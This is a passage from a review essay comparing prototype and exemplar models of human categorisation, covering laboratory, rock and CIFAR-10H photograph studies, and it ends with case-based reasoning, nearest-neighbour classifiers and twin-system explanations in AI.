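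Whether this defence is legitimate depends on what γ stands for. Nosofsky and Palmeri's 1997 random-walk model offers a psychological interpretation. In the model, a person retrieves memories one at a time, and each memory favours A with probability S(A) / [S(A) + S(B)]. She answers once one category leads by a fixed number of memories. If that number is three, the probability of answering "A" is exactly what the choice rule gives with γ = 3. On this interpretation, γ measures how much evidence a person gathers before answering.

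γ also gives the exemplar model a freedom that it does not give the prototype model based on Shepard's rule, where only the product cγ matters. With it, the exemplar model can produce the very pattern that seemed to require a prototype. The early errors therefore no longer count against exemplar theory, but they don't count for it either, since a prototype explains them without help from γ.

### Dot patterns that never repeat

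A similar dispute arose over dot patterns. People accept new patterns less readily the further they are from the unseen prototype, and Smith and Minda reported that this typicality gradient is too steep for the exemplar model. In the idealised case of nine studied patterns, with c = 1, a pattern 0.3 from the prototype in a new direction is 1.04 from each studied pattern. Its summed similarity is 3.17, which is 4% below the prototype's 3.31, whereas its similarity to a stored average is 26% below the prototype's. If people accept the close variant much less readily than the prototype, the exemplar model has difficulty explaining the difference.

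However, the usual test contains many patterns clustered around the prototype, and people can learn from them even without feedback. In an experiment by Zaki and Nosofsky (2007), learning during the test produced an extreme advantage for highly distorted patterns and flattened the gradient for the standard ones. A steep gradient therefore at least partly reflects what people saw during the test, which makes it weaker evidence of how they stored the training patterns.

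In 2019 Homa and colleagues trained one group of people on dot patterns that never repeated. These people later classified new patterns accurately but could not tell patterns they had seen from new ones that were equally distorted. People who trained on a small set of repeating patterns learnt the categories no faster. Both results seem hard to explain if people classify by remembering individual patterns, as exemplar theory holds.

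Hu and Nosofsky (2022), in *Exemplar-Model Account of Categorization and Recognition When Training Instances Never Repeat*, showed by simulation that exemplar models predict good classification without recognition. As in Nosofsky and Zaki's account of amnesic patients, the exact match is hard to notice, but the cause is the large number of studied patterns rather than poor memory. In the idealised case at c = 1, when nine patterns have been studied, an old pattern has about a third more summed similarity than an equally distorted new one. With a hundred studied patterns, the sums are 25.07 and 24.31, a difference of about 3%. Both are still about 36 times the sum for an unrelated pattern, so classification remains easy. In the nine-pattern case, showing each pattern eleven times multiplies both sums by eleven, so the old pattern is just as distinctive as before.

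This argument does not explain the learning speeds, because an exemplar model predicts that people learn faster when patterns repeat. In new experiments by Hu and Nosofsky, people did learn substantially faster with repeated patterns. Because this conflicts with the null result on speed from Homa and colleagues, that result is not a reliable objection to exemplar theory. Accurate classification without recognition is not an objection either, but it isn't evidence for exemplars, because a person who had stored only an average would show it too.

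### Delay and how often items return

In Medin and Schaffer's first experiment, people forgot the training cards faster than the new ones. Over a week, average ratings fell from 5.3 to 4.4 for the training cards and from 3.9 to 3.8 for the new cards, on a scale where 3.5 is chance. Many new cards started near chance, so their ratings had little room to fall. On the three new cards that were clearly above chance, people kept 64% of their lead over chance, compared with 41% on the training cards.

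Memory for particular items fades faster than general knowledge, yet Smith and Minda found that people rely more on particular items later in learning. Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang (2024), in *Reconciling categorization and memory via environmental statistics*, noted this apparent conflict and suggested that the experiments had created the shift towards particular items. In a typical study, every word appears once in each round of 14 trials, so a word from the start of the experiment is as likely to return as a recent one. In newspaper headlines, parents' speech and e-mail, the longer ago a word last occurred, the less likely it is to occur again, so a memory adapted to these settings can let old items fade.

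Devraj and colleagues tested this with Smith and Minda's 14 words, including the exceptions, and 60 people in each of two conditions. Each person completed 616 trials. In the control condition, each word appeared once per round, 44 times in all. In the other condition, a new word entered every 35 trials, appeared often at first and then less and less, and disappeared after 350 trials. The exemplar model's advantage over the prototype model grew with time in the control condition, as it had in Smith and Minda's 1998 study, but shrank in the other condition. Further experiments with different numbers of exceptions gave the same pattern, and the main conclusions held when they added γ, a guessing rate or memory strengths to the models.

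The experiment shows that learners do not always move from prototypes to exemplars, but it is less clear that fading alone caused the reversal. In the second condition, "early" meant the period just after a word entered, when it was frequent, and "late" meant the period when it had become rare. In the control condition, the terms referred to stages of the whole experiment. The first words also entered when there were few others to confuse them with, as Devraj and colleagues acknowledge. They note that other schedules might avoid this while still reproducing the natural pattern of recurrence.

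### Both representations in one task

The experiments described so far tested one theory against the other, but a person might both form an average and remember particular items. Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, looked for both in the brain activity of 29 people. One earlier imaging study had found brain regions whose activity matched only the exemplar model, while another had found regions that matched only the prototype model.

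The participants learnt two species of cartoon animal, Febbles and Badoons, that varied on eight yes-or-no features. Every training animal differed from its species' prototype on two of these features. The researchers chose animals this close to the prototype to encourage averaging. They showed each animal with its label and asked for no response, to encourage memory for individuals. Each of the four study rounds ended with a short test, and a longer test followed the last round.

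During the short tests, people were more accurate the closer an animal was to its prototype, as prototype theory predicts. They were also right on 83% of the training animals but only 77% of new animals equally far from the prototype, a difference that a prototype alone does not predict. By the final test, the advantage for training animals was no longer reliable. In the first half of learning, the prototype and exemplar models fitted about equally well for 66% of participants. The prototype model fitted better for 56% of participants in the second half and 66% in the final test.

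The researchers calculated how similar each test animal was to the stored prototypes and to the stored category members, then looked for brain regions whose activity rose and fell with each measure. During learning, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (behind the forehead) and the front of the hippocampus followed the prototype model, while activity in the inferior frontal gyrus and lateral parietal cortex followed the exemplar model. In the final test, they found regions that followed the prototype model but none that followed the exemplar model.

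This supports the idea that people can form both kinds of representation in a single task, and the regions match those from the two earlier studies. It is weaker evidence that one region stores averages and another stores cases, because the lateral frontal and parietal regions also help people keep similar memories apart and recall details, so activity there may reflect the effort of retrieval. The trend is also the opposite of Smith and Minda's, with prototypes becoming more prominent over time. The categories had no exceptions, and people studied the animals without feedback, so they did not have to memorise individual animals.

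### Circles and artificial learners

Most of these tests use categories that have a centre. In *Do People Know More Than Exemplar Models Would Predict?*, Glass and Kurtz (2024) had people learn two categories laid out as concentric circles in feature space. Both categories average to the common centre, so a model with one prototype per category cannot distinguish them, whereas the GCM can. If the inner circle has a radius of 1 and the outer one a radius of 2, with equally many members and c = 1, the GCM assigns an item at the centre to the inner circle with probability exp(−1) / [exp(−1) + exp(−2)], or 73%.

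Glass and Kurtz tested whether people learn more than the remembered points, such as that each category forms a ring. They used new items matched for similarity to the training items, so that any systematic difference in people's answers would have to come from knowledge of the whole shape. They present the work as a challenge to exemplar models in the laboratory task with artificial categories, which usually favours those models. The work was published as a one-paragraph abstract without figures, which is too little to judge how large any such effect is. Evidence that people learn the whole shape would not support the usual prototype theory either, since a prototype is an average and does not record that the items form a ring.

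Artificial learners offer another kind of test, because researchers know how they were built and trained. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, had a language model write about 10,000 category-learning problems, such as deciding whether a food is healthy from its sodium, fat and protein content. They then trained a neural network, with no built-in prototypes or similarity formula, to solve new problems from the examples in each one. The researchers fitted the prototype and exemplar models to the network's answers in blocks of 56 trials, as they did with people's answers, and report that the network reproduces the main features of human category learning.

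Jagadish and colleagues describe people as moving from exemplars to prototypes, whereas Smith and Minda found that learners of large categories moved from prototypes to exemplars. Jagadish and colleagues' account of the human trend therefore needs checking before anyone uses the network's behaviour to explain it. More generally, researchers can fit either model to a learner that contains neither, so the better-fitting model describes the learner's answers but not necessarily how it reached them.

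### What a good fit shows

Wills and Pothos (2012), in *On the adequacy of current empirical evaluations of formal models of categorization*, criticise the practice of choosing between models by how much error remains after fitting. Researchers usually compare a few models on a few results and choose new parameter values for each data set. A model can therefore fit every data set separately even if no single set of parameter values fits them all. For instance, the exemplar model's sensitivity had to be 9.3 at the end of one of Smith and Minda's experiments and 20 at the end of another, and the model provides no way to predict these values in advance.

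Wills and Pothos would instead count how many established findings a well-defined model gets right, and what proportion of the findings it ought to explain. A success should be ordinal, meaning that the model puts conditions in the right order, as the context model does for 1010 and 1110, even if its percentages are a little off. It should also be penetrable, meaning that researchers can see why the model succeeds, and irreversible, meaning that changing the parameters to accommodate another result does not undo it. By this standard, accounting for the early misclassification of exceptions counts for more than a difference of 0.09 in average error. The γ defence has some value because researchers can follow how it works, but it would have more if theorists could say beforehand when γ should be high.

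Smith and Minda conclude from the experimental record that exemplar processes alone are not enough, and that a theory needs both prototypes and exemplars, whose influence changes with the stage of learning and the structure of the categories. Nosofsky and Johansen reply that a single exemplar system can produce these apparent shifts, because similarity depends on context. In their account, when people attend to different features, or become more or less sensitive to differences between items, the same stored examples produce answers that look as if they came from a prototype or a rule.

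The exemplar explanation is simpler because it covers the exceptions, the dot patterns and the 5-4 cards with one formula. But it depends mostly on attention, c and γ, which researchers usually estimate after seeing participants' answers. Nosofsky and Johansen suggest that principles of adaptive learning may explain how people set attention and sensitivity. If those principles predicted the settings for a new set of categories, a prototype-like result would support exemplar theory. Without such predictions, the same result fits both theories.

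## Tests with natural categories

Researchers cannot design natural categories, such as birds or granite, so that the two theories make different predictions. To test the theories on such categories, they need to know how people perceive the members and which members each person remembers. *Food, mammals, & countries* describes how Storms, Smits and colleagues studied perception. They collected judgements of how similar fruits, vegetables and other everyday things were, turned the judgements into maps by multidimensional scaling, and used the maps in both prototype and exemplar models. The maps do not show which members each person remembers.

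Researchers often don't know which examples of a natural category a person has learnt from, and they have dealt with this in two ways. Nosofsky and colleagues teach people types of rock that few of them knew before, so they know every example each person has learnt from. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, used photographs of familiar things such as cats and trucks, and collected more than 500,000 judgements to make up for not knowing what people remembered. The rock studies favour exemplar theory, but prototype models did about as well as exemplar models in the photograph study.

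### Rocks learnt from known examples

In *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*, Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel taught novices to classify pictures of rocks and applied an exemplar model with few parameters to the novices' answers. Most of the group's early experiments used only three training rocks per category and tested people straight after training, which makes it easy to rely on memory of individual rocks.

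In 2020 Nosofsky and colleagues tested exemplar theory under less favourable conditions. People learnt ten types of igneous rock, such as granite, obsidian and pumice, from 90 photographs, seeing each one six times with feedback. Each type had nine training rocks, which earlier researchers had considered enough to encourage averaging. Of the 67 people recruited, 58 returned for a second test a week later, when memories of individual rocks should have faded.

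The researchers also altered pictures of three training rocks of each type, making each rock slightly lighter or darker, rotating it and trimming its outline. A separate check confirmed that people found these copies similar to the originals but could easily tell them apart. Both tests mixed the 90 training rocks with the 30 copies and 30 other new rocks.

The idealised dot patterns show why the copies are useful. The example again has nine studied patterns and c = 2, but now includes a copy at a distance of 0.3 from one of them.

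| Item | Summed similarity to the nine members | Similarity to their average |
|---|---|---|
| Studied pattern | 1.47 | 0.15 |
| Altered copy | 1.02 | 0.15 |
| Other new pattern | 0.53 | 0.12 |

A copy is a new item very close to one remembered member, so exemplar theory predicts a large advantage for it over other new items. The average of the nine members is only slightly closer to the copy than to the other new pattern.

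In both tests people were most accurate on the training rocks, less accurate on the copies, and least accurate on the other new rocks. This order held for most of the ten types, but not for basalt or diorite. The models partly explain these exceptions. The researchers chose the pictures at random, and the copies of these two types seem to have fallen in a part of the feature space where types are hard to tell apart.

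Nosofsky and colleagues then fitted the GCM, a prototype model, and a model that combines prototypes with rote memory of the training rocks. All three used the same feature space, made up of the eight dimensions from the similarity ratings and five more that people had rated directly, such as holes and greenness. The table gives each model's BIC (lower is better).

| Model | Free parameters | BIC, immediate test | BIC, one week later |
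|---|---|---|---|
| GCM | 7 | 39,952 | 46,921 |
| Prototype | 6 | 45,304 | 49,461 |
| Prototype plus rote memory | 7 | 41,090 | 47,350 |

Each test produced 26,100 answers (58 people, 150 pictures, three showings each), so the penalty for an extra parameter is only about 10 points, and the GCM's lead is far too large to be chance. The lead per answer is modest, however. In the immediate test, the GCM gave people's actual answers a probability that was on average 11% higher than the prototype model's, roughly the difference between 0.55 and 0.50. A week later the advantage was 5%. The GCM's advantage over the rote-memory model was about 2% in the immediate test and 1% a week later.

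We would expect the lead to shrink if memories of individual rocks fade. The GCM represents this fading mostly as lower sensitivity, which makes its predictions more like those of a prototype model. Even so, the copies kept their advantage after a week. The rote-memory model predicted accuracy on training rocks correctly but underestimated accuracy on copies. In the 2022 journal version, Nosofsky and colleagues again conclude that people use remembered rocks to generalise to new ones and do not merely recall the old rocks' labels.

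People also classified the ordinary new rocks better than the GCM predicted. A mixed model that generalised from both exemplars and prototypes fitted slightly better but still underestimated people's accuracy on these rocks. Nosofsky and colleagues suspect that the feature space is incomplete because the ratings missed features that learners notice and that tie a rock type together. This is plausible, since they had added the five extra dimensions for that reason. But until researchers identify the missing features, they could defend the theory against almost any shortfall in the same way.

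The BIC figures may exaggerate the GCM's lead over the prototype model, because the researchers fitted the models to the pooled answers of all 58 people, and Smith and Minda had found that pooling puts the prototype model at a disadvantage. The advantage of the copies is stronger evidence because it does not depend on fitting a model. It implies that to predict how well someone will classify a new rock, we need to know which rocks she has studied. Two rocks that are equally typical of granite can differ in difficulty because one of them resembles a rock she has seen.

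### Recognising the rocks

A model's fit to classification data cannot show that people retrieve memories of particular rocks, because learning can produce habitual responses that already reflect the summed similarities. Nosofsky and Meagher (2022), in *Retention of Exemplar-Specific Information in Learning of Real-World High-Dimensional Categories*, therefore also asked people whether they had seen each rock before. They analysed data from 82 online participants who had learnt to sort 180 rocks into the broad categories of igneous, metamorphic and sedimentary. The test added 60 altered copies and 300 other new rocks.

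The table shows how often people called each kind of rock "old" and what three models predicted. The cluster model is Anderson's rational model.

| | Training rocks that had copies | Altered copies | Other new rocks | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 57% | 41% | 36% | |
| Prototype model | 43% | 43% | 43% | 60,628 |
| Cluster model | 45% | 44% | 42% | 60,289 |
| Exemplar model | 56% | 45% | 36% | 58,678 |

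A learner who stored only the average of each division could hardly tell old rocks from new ones. The cluster model did little better, since a rock and its copy activate the same clusters. The exemplar model reproduced the overall order but could not explain why people recognised some training rocks much more often than others, because it gives every training rock a similarity of 1 to its own memory.

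Nosofsky and Meagher improved the fit (to a BIC of 58,303) by letting rocks with unusual features, such as a piece of obsidian with red swirls, match people's memories of those same rocks more strongly. They measured unusualness with a separate group's ratings but estimated its effect from the recognition data. In *Tests of a hybrid-similarity exemplar model of context-dependent memorability*, Nosofsky, Ehinger and Osth (2025) tested this version on how well people remember rocks from different study lists.

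The results show that people keep information about individual rocks while learning categories. Someone who believes in separate memory systems could accept this and still deny that people use the information to classify. Confidence in a rock's category was only weakly correlated (0.29) with how often people called the rock "old". The exemplar model does not require a close relation, because only recognition depends on a rock's total similarity to everything studied.

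### Ten thousand photographs

Battleday and colleagues took their pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that computer scientists use to test image recognition. The photographs fall into ten categories: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each of 2,570 online participants labelled 200 pictures as quickly and accurately as possible, which gave about 50 answers for each of 10,000 pictures. The researchers call these 511,400 answers CIFAR-10H.

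People chose the official label 95% of the time, and everyone agreed on about a third of the pictures. Because of the low resolution, people disagreed substantially on roughly 1,200 pictures, most often over whether they showed a cat or a dog, a deer or a horse, or an automobile or a truck. These pictures are the most informative, because a model has to predict how the answers divide, for example 60% "dog" and 40% "cat".

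The models compare positions using a simplified Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much a category varies. The distance from item i to a prototype p is

d(i, p) = Σₘ (xᵢₘ − pₘ)² / σₘ²

where σₘ² is the category's variance on dimension m, a measure of its spread. A difference of 2 counts as 4 if the variance is 1, but only as 1 if the variance is 4. The full Mahalanobis distance also allows for features that vary together, but even this many answers were too few to estimate that. Similarity is exp(−d), and because d contains squared differences, it follows a bell-shaped curve instead of Shepard's exponential.

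Allowing each category its own variance has much the same effect as giving each its own sensitivity. In the running example, A (members at 1, 2, 3 and 10) has an average of 4 and a variance of 12.5, and B (members at 6, 7 and 8) has an average of 7 and a variance of 0.67. Dividing squared distance by variance puts item 10.5 at 6.5² / 12.5 = 3.4 from A's prototype and 3.5² / 0.67 = 18.4 from B's. The model therefore assigns it to A almost every time, whereas the simple prototype model did so 5% of the time. As before, the drawback is that item 6, a member of B, is also usually assigned to A, here 76% of the time, because B's variance is so small that even a slight deviation from its average produces a large distance.

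Battleday and colleagues chose the variances that best predicted people's answers, rather than calculating them from the category members. The variances are therefore free parameters, and their number depends on the number of features. The table gives the count for a network with 456 features.

| Model | What the distance allows | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Classic prototype | The same variance everywhere | 1 |
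| Linear prototype | One variance per feature, shared by all categories | 457 |
| Quadratic prototype | One variance per feature for each category | 4,561 |
| Exemplar without attention | One overall sensitivity | 2 |
| Exemplar with attention | One weight per feature, shared by all categories | 458 |

The exemplar models compared each picture with the members of all ten categories, 1,000 in each, instead of with ten averages.

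The researchers also had to choose the dimensions, since nobody had rated the similarity of 10,000 photographs. They tried five sets of features: the raw pixels, a hand-designed description of edges, the internal code of a network that had learnt without labels to generate images, and the internal activity of two networks, AlexNet and DenseNet, that had learnt to label the ten categories. AlexNet classifies 82% of the test pictures correctly and DenseNet 93%.

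The choice of features affected the fit much more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. All the models predicted people's categorisations well with features from AlexNet or DenseNet and poorly with the other three sets. The two good sets came from networks trained on category labels, unlike the other three. The number of features does not explain the difference, since the edge description has 324 and DenseNet has 456. The type of network does not explain it either, since the generating network was also built for images.

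With every set of features, the linear and quadratic prototype models did about as well as the exemplar model. On DenseNet's features, the best prototype model was 2% better than the exemplar model, and 3% better than the network's own output, at predicting people's second most common answer for a picture. *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, reported that prototype models outperformed exemplar models. The published version claims only that they are comparable, which is the safer conclusion given such small differences.

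For a new photograph of something familiar, distance from ten category averages predicts how people's answers will divide about as well as comparison with thousands of stored pictures, but only if researchers can also adjust the importance of each feature to match people's answers. The classic prototype model, which has a single parameter, did worse than the networks themselves.

### Why more dimensions help prototypes

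Battleday and colleagues used simulations to explain why their result differs from most laboratory findings. They generated artificial categories of increasing complexity, some made up of two separate clusters, and varied the number of dimensions and training items. With few dimensions and complex categories, exemplar models became more accurate than prototype models as the number of training items increased. With many dimensions and many training items, the two were equally accurate.

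A prototype model with shared variances can only draw flat boundaries between categories, but there are more ways to place a flat boundary in a space with more dimensions. No single cut-off separates the categories in the running example, but a straight line could if the items had a second feature on which 10 resembled 1, 2 and 3. Laboratory categories usually have two to six dimensions, while the rock space has 13 and the feature sets that predicted people's responses well had several hundred.

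The simulations show that a flat boundary can be good enough, but they don't show that people use one. They also measured how well the models found the correct category, whereas the photograph study measured how well the models predicted people's choices, including their mistakes.

### Learning features and categories together

AlexNet and DenseNet learn features that let their last layer separate the categories with flat boundaries, and Battleday and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour prototype models. They point out that the result also held for pixels and edge descriptions, which were not designed to be separated by flat boundaries. But this is weaker support than it seems, because no model predicted people's categorisations well with those features.

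In *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020) learned image features separately for each theory. They replaced the last layer of an image-recognition network with a set of points, or centres, for each category. The network classifies a picture by its summed similarity to each category's centres. With one centre per category, it is a prototype model; with 5,000, one for each training picture in the category, it is an exemplar model; and with any number in between, it is a cluster model. Training adjusts the features and centres together, using only the correct labels. The researchers used people's answers, from CIFAR-10H, only to test the models.

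The table shows the average error over ten training runs for two networks, All-CNN and ResNet. The error is lower when a model gives more probability to the answers people chose. An error of 0.45 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and an error of 0.78 to 46%.

| Model | Error with All-CNN | Error with ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| One centre per category | 0.55 | 0.72 |
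| Several centres per category | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 5,000 centres per category | 0.57 | 0.74 |

All three category representations predicted people's responses better than the unmodified network did, although accuracy on the correct labels barely changed (between 92.1% and 92.5% for All-CNN). Prototypes and exemplars performed almost equally well. With All-CNN, about ten centres per category predicted people's responses best, and about 25 gave the highest accuracy. This agrees with the laboratory evidence for partial abstraction, but the advantage did not appear with ResNet. Singh and colleagues also reported only the best of the cluster models, which makes these models look slightly better than they are.

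Each of the 5,000 centres starts from a training picture, but training then moves it to wherever it best helps the network sort the categories, so the centres are not memories of 5,000 pictures. The comparison shows how many points a category needs, but gives little evidence about whether people store actual cases. It suggests predicting people's uncertainty about a new photograph from its distance to a few points per category.

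Another compromise keeps a single prototype but adds information about how members vary. Hong and Wang (2023), in *A Rational Model of Dimension-reduced Human Categorization*, describe each category by its average and one principal component, the direction in which its members differ most. For spoons this direction might run from small and metal to large and wooden, a correlation that separate variances for size and material cannot capture. On CIFAR-10H, one direction per category predicted people's answers well, and adding more directions helped little.

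Their model also predicts how people generalise from a single known member of a category. One member can't show how the category varies, so the model assumes that it varies in the same direction as familiar categories. If someone's known categories vary in size but hardly in colour, she should accept a larger version of the single member more readily than a differently coloured one. Hong and Wang tested this with simple images that varied in size and colour. People generalised as predicted, and the model fitted their answers better than the classic models did.

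### Why the studies disagree

Nosofsky and colleagues raised three objections to the 2019 version of the photograph study. They doubted that the activity of a network trained to classify images corresponds to the basic features people perceive. They noted that the successful prototype models had ten times as many free parameters in the distance formula as the exemplar model. They also pointed out that nobody knows which cats and trucks the participants had seen in their lives.

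The objection about parameters applies to the quadratic prototype model but not to the linear one, which has about as many parameters as the exemplar model with attention and still did about as well. Battleday and colleagues also chose parameters on one part of the data and checked them on another, which guards against overfitting. However, they used Akaike's criterion, which penalises extra parameters only lightly. It penalises the quadratic model by about 8,200 points more than the linear one, whereas the BIC, which the rock study used, would penalise it by about 54,000 more. Battleday and colleagues did not try an exemplar model with separate variances for each category, because it would have needed too much computation, so the most flexible prototype model had no exemplar counterpart.

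A more serious problem is that researchers don't know which examples a person learned from, and this probably affects exemplar models more than prototype models. The average of 1,000 photographs of birds will be close to the average of another 1,000, so a person's real prototype may resemble the estimated one even if she has never seen any of the photographs. But the remembered bird most similar to a new one differs from person to person, so an exemplar model that uses substitute photographs loses the kind of information that made the altered rocks easier to classify.

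Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, object that a model built on people's similarity ratings assumes part of what it should explain, which is how people come to see two rocks as alike. Such a model also can't be applied to cats or music until someone collects new ratings. Researchers added the extra rock dimensions after finding that learners used them to tell the types apart, so these dimensions, like the network features, partly reflect the categories. But every rock model used the same space, so this does not explain why the GCM outperformed the others.

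Bennett and Gobet read the photograph study as showing that the exemplar advantage disappears with natural images. The rock results count against such a general conclusion, because rocks are natural too. Bennett and Gobet's criticism of models that predict only the average participant is stronger. Two people may hear the same unfamiliar piece, one as Mozart and the other as Beethoven, and a model of pooled answers can at best predict how many people will give each answer. Their own model, CogAct, builds stored patterns, or chunks, from raw musical scores, and they fit it to individual listeners' judgements. CogAct is neither a prototype model nor the GCM, so it does not settle which of these describes an individual better.

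### Compact and dispersed categories

The shape of a category may explain more of the disagreement than any of these objections. Without the exception at 10, the running example has two compact categories, A with members at 1, 2 and 3 and B with members at 6, 7 and 8. With c and γ at 1, the simple prototype model and the GCM then differ by less than one percentage point on every item in the earlier tables. Both give item 4 a 73% chance of being an A, and item 10.5 a chance below 1%. The choice between the theories matters in practice only when a category is dispersed or a new item lies unusually close to a particular member.

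A network that learns to label ten categories pulls the members of each category together and pushes the categories apart. Cats and trucks are therefore more compact in its features than in the pixels, so we should expect prototype and exemplar models to perform almost equally well on those features. We don't know whether the categories are as compact in people's minds.

Some natural categories are dispersed. Igneous rocks include pale, coarse granite and black, glassy obsidian, because geologists classify rocks by how they formed rather than how they look. The average igneous rock resembles neither. In the second experiment of *On Learning Natural-Science Categories That Violate the Family-Resemblance Principle* (2017), people learnt high-level categories that were either compact or dispersed. One group learnt only the high-level names, while another also had to learn the subtypes, such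 as granite. Having to learn the subtypes as well helped with dispersed categories but hindered with compact ones.

The researchers interpret this using an exemplar model. Such a model could produce the result if learning subtypes makes people more sensitive to differences between rocks. This sensitivity matters most when a category's members are scattered among those of other categories, as with the exception at 10 in the running example. A cluster model could also explain the result if learners use each subtype name to work out where a separate cluster belongs.

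*Learning hierarchically organized science categories* points out limits of the experiment. The researchers chose subtypes that made the categories compact or dispersed, so the mix was not what a geology student would meet. Another limit is that participants who learnt subtypes answered with a combined name such as "igneous-granite", which the researchers counted as correct if the first half was right.

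Dispersion does not fully explain the rock results. The ten types in the 2020 experiment were single subtypes, which Nosofsky and colleagues describe as having typical rocks at their centres, yet the GCM still did better. This fits the evidence from the altered copies that closeness to one studied rock matters even in a category with a centre.

For the broad divisions, the two theories make opposite predictions about new rocks. Suppose someone has learnt "igneous" from granite and obsidian, and then sees a new piece of obsidian and a grey, medium-grained rock halfway between granite and obsidian. Prototype theory predicts that she will be more confident that the grey rock is igneous, because it is closer to the average of the rocks she learnt from. Exemplar theory predicts that she will be more confident about the obsidian, because it closely resembles a rock she remembers.

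## How AI systems explain by cases and by prototypes

AI systems that explain by example can show particular cases or representative ones. Some of these systems are based on research into how people think, while others use little from that research besides the word "prototype".

### Case-based reasoning and PROTOS

Lopez De Mantaras, Faltings and colleagues define case-based reasoning as solving new problems by reusing the solutions to similar past problems, adapting them if necessary. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, gave the standard account, a cycle of four steps. Suppose a program estimates house prices. It retrieves a similar house that sold for £300,000. It reuses that price, adapted to £330,000 because the new house has an extra bedroom. When the house sells for £320,000, the program revises its estimate. Finally, it retains the new house and its sale price for later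 use. *Towards case-based medical learning in radiological decision making using content-based image retrieval* describes revision as the step that turns a suggested solution into a confirmed one, so the program stores the actual sale price rather than its estimate.

Psychologists have found that car mechanics, physicians and people learning to program often work from earlier cases, and this encouraged computer scientists to build programs that do the same. The evidence is about problem solving and does not show that people sort birds or rocks this way. A case-based program usually works from one case or a few, whereas the GCM adds up an item's similarity to every remembered member of a category. In exemplar theory, the closest idea to case-based reasoning is Medin and Schaffer's suggestion that people might answer from the first item they retrieve.

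In classification, the retrieved solution is a label, which the program can usually copy unchanged. The retrieved case also serves as the explanation. For example, the program can explain that a patient probably has a disease because she resembles an earlier patient who had it.

In *Concept Learning and Heuristic Classification in Weak-Theory Domains*, Porter, Bareiss and Holte (1990) applied the exemplar idea to classification. They argued that programs relying on general descriptions of categories are largely ineffective in fields with a weak theory, where nobody can state dependable rules for sorting cases. Their program, PROTOS, stored individual cases instead, although its name suggests prototypes. They applied it mainly to diagnosing hearing disorders.

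Porter and colleagues point out that storing exemplars creates two new problems, determining similarity and indexing the cases so that the program can find the relevant ones. Psychologists avoid both problems in laboratory experiments. In Medin and Schaffer's 5-4 design, the experimenter chose the four features, and a model can compare a new card with all nine training cards. In a hospital, however, two patients' records may list different tests in different words, and there may be thousands of records. PROTOS obtained much of the knowledge it needed from a human expert, who corrected its diagnoses and explained why a finding mattered.

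PROTOS therefore takes its central idea, that a category can consist of remembered cases, from exemplar theory, but it does not use the theory's formulas. In *Book Review*, Reich (1991) lists psychological validity, machine learning and human-computer interaction among the issues that Bareiss's book about the program touches on. PROTOS was designed to acquire an expert's knowledge, and it did not need to reproduce human mistakes.

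### Nearest neighbours and twin systems

The simplest exemplar method in machine learning is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new item the label of the most similar stored item. A widely used variant gives it the most common label among the k most similar items. In the running example, with A at 1, 2, 3 and 10 and B at 6, 7 and 8, the nearest neighbour of item 10.5 is the A at 10, so the item is labelled A. With k = 3 the neighbours are 10, 8 and 7, so it is labelled B by two to one. The GCM gives A an 83% chance because it weights each member by its similarity, while the k = 3 classifier counts the B at 7 as much as the A at 10.

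Zubek and Kuncheva trace nearest-neighbour classification to Fix and Hodges's work in 1952, about 25 years before the context model, so it cannot derive from exemplar theory.

The neighbour shown by a nearest-neighbour classifier is exactly what determined its answer. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which do not use stored cases after training. Researchers can still look for similar training cases, but the resulting explanation is post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces it for a finished model.

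A twin system pairs a neural network with a case-based system that uses the same training data. The network gives the answer, and the case-based system retrieves a case to explain it. Twin systems mainly use retrieval, one of the four steps of case-based reasoning. According to *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019), a systematic review by Keane and Kenny found 21 earlier systems of this type. The review, *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019), credits a South Korean group that worked on the idea from around 1999 as apparently the first to pair the two for explanation.

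Which neighbour a method finds depends on the space in which it measures distance. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes the main options. Distance between the raw inputs, such as pixels, reveals something about the data but little about the network. Distance in the network's last hidden layer (the activations from which it computes its answer) takes the network into account but treats all activations as equally important. Other methods weight the features. The Korean group mostly used global weights, which are the same for every item. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) used local ones. They made many slightly altered copies of an item, recorded the network's answers, fitted a linear model to those answers, and used its coefficients as weights in the search for neighbours.

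Kenny and Keane's method multiplies each activation by the weight of its connection to the predicted class. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) calls the result a feature contribution. If aₘ(x) is activation m for item x, and wₘ is the weight that connects it to the predicted class, then

contribution: cₘ(x) = wₘ aₘ(x)

distance: d(x, y) = √(Σₘ [cₘ(x) − cₘ(y)]²)

Take a made-up network with two activations, whose weights for "granite" are 2 and 0.1.

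| Rock | Activations | Distance by activations | Contributions | Distance by contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rock | 3 and 1 | | 6 and 0.1 | |
| Training rock P | 3 and 5 | 4 | 6 and 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Training rock Q | 2 and 1 | 1 | 4 and 0.1 | 2 |

Comparing activations makes Q the nearest case, but comparing contributions makes it P, because the activation on which P differs from the case being explained hardly affects the score for granite. The connection weights stretch the space as attention weights do in the GCM. But psychologists estimate attention weights from people's choices, while the connection weights come from the network, so a reader may attend to something else.

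*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* gives the example of a network that misread a handwritten 6 as a 1. The neighbour retrieved from the training data was a 1, which helps to explain the mistake. But the neighbour did not cause it. The network would still answer "1" if someone deleted that picture from the data after training.

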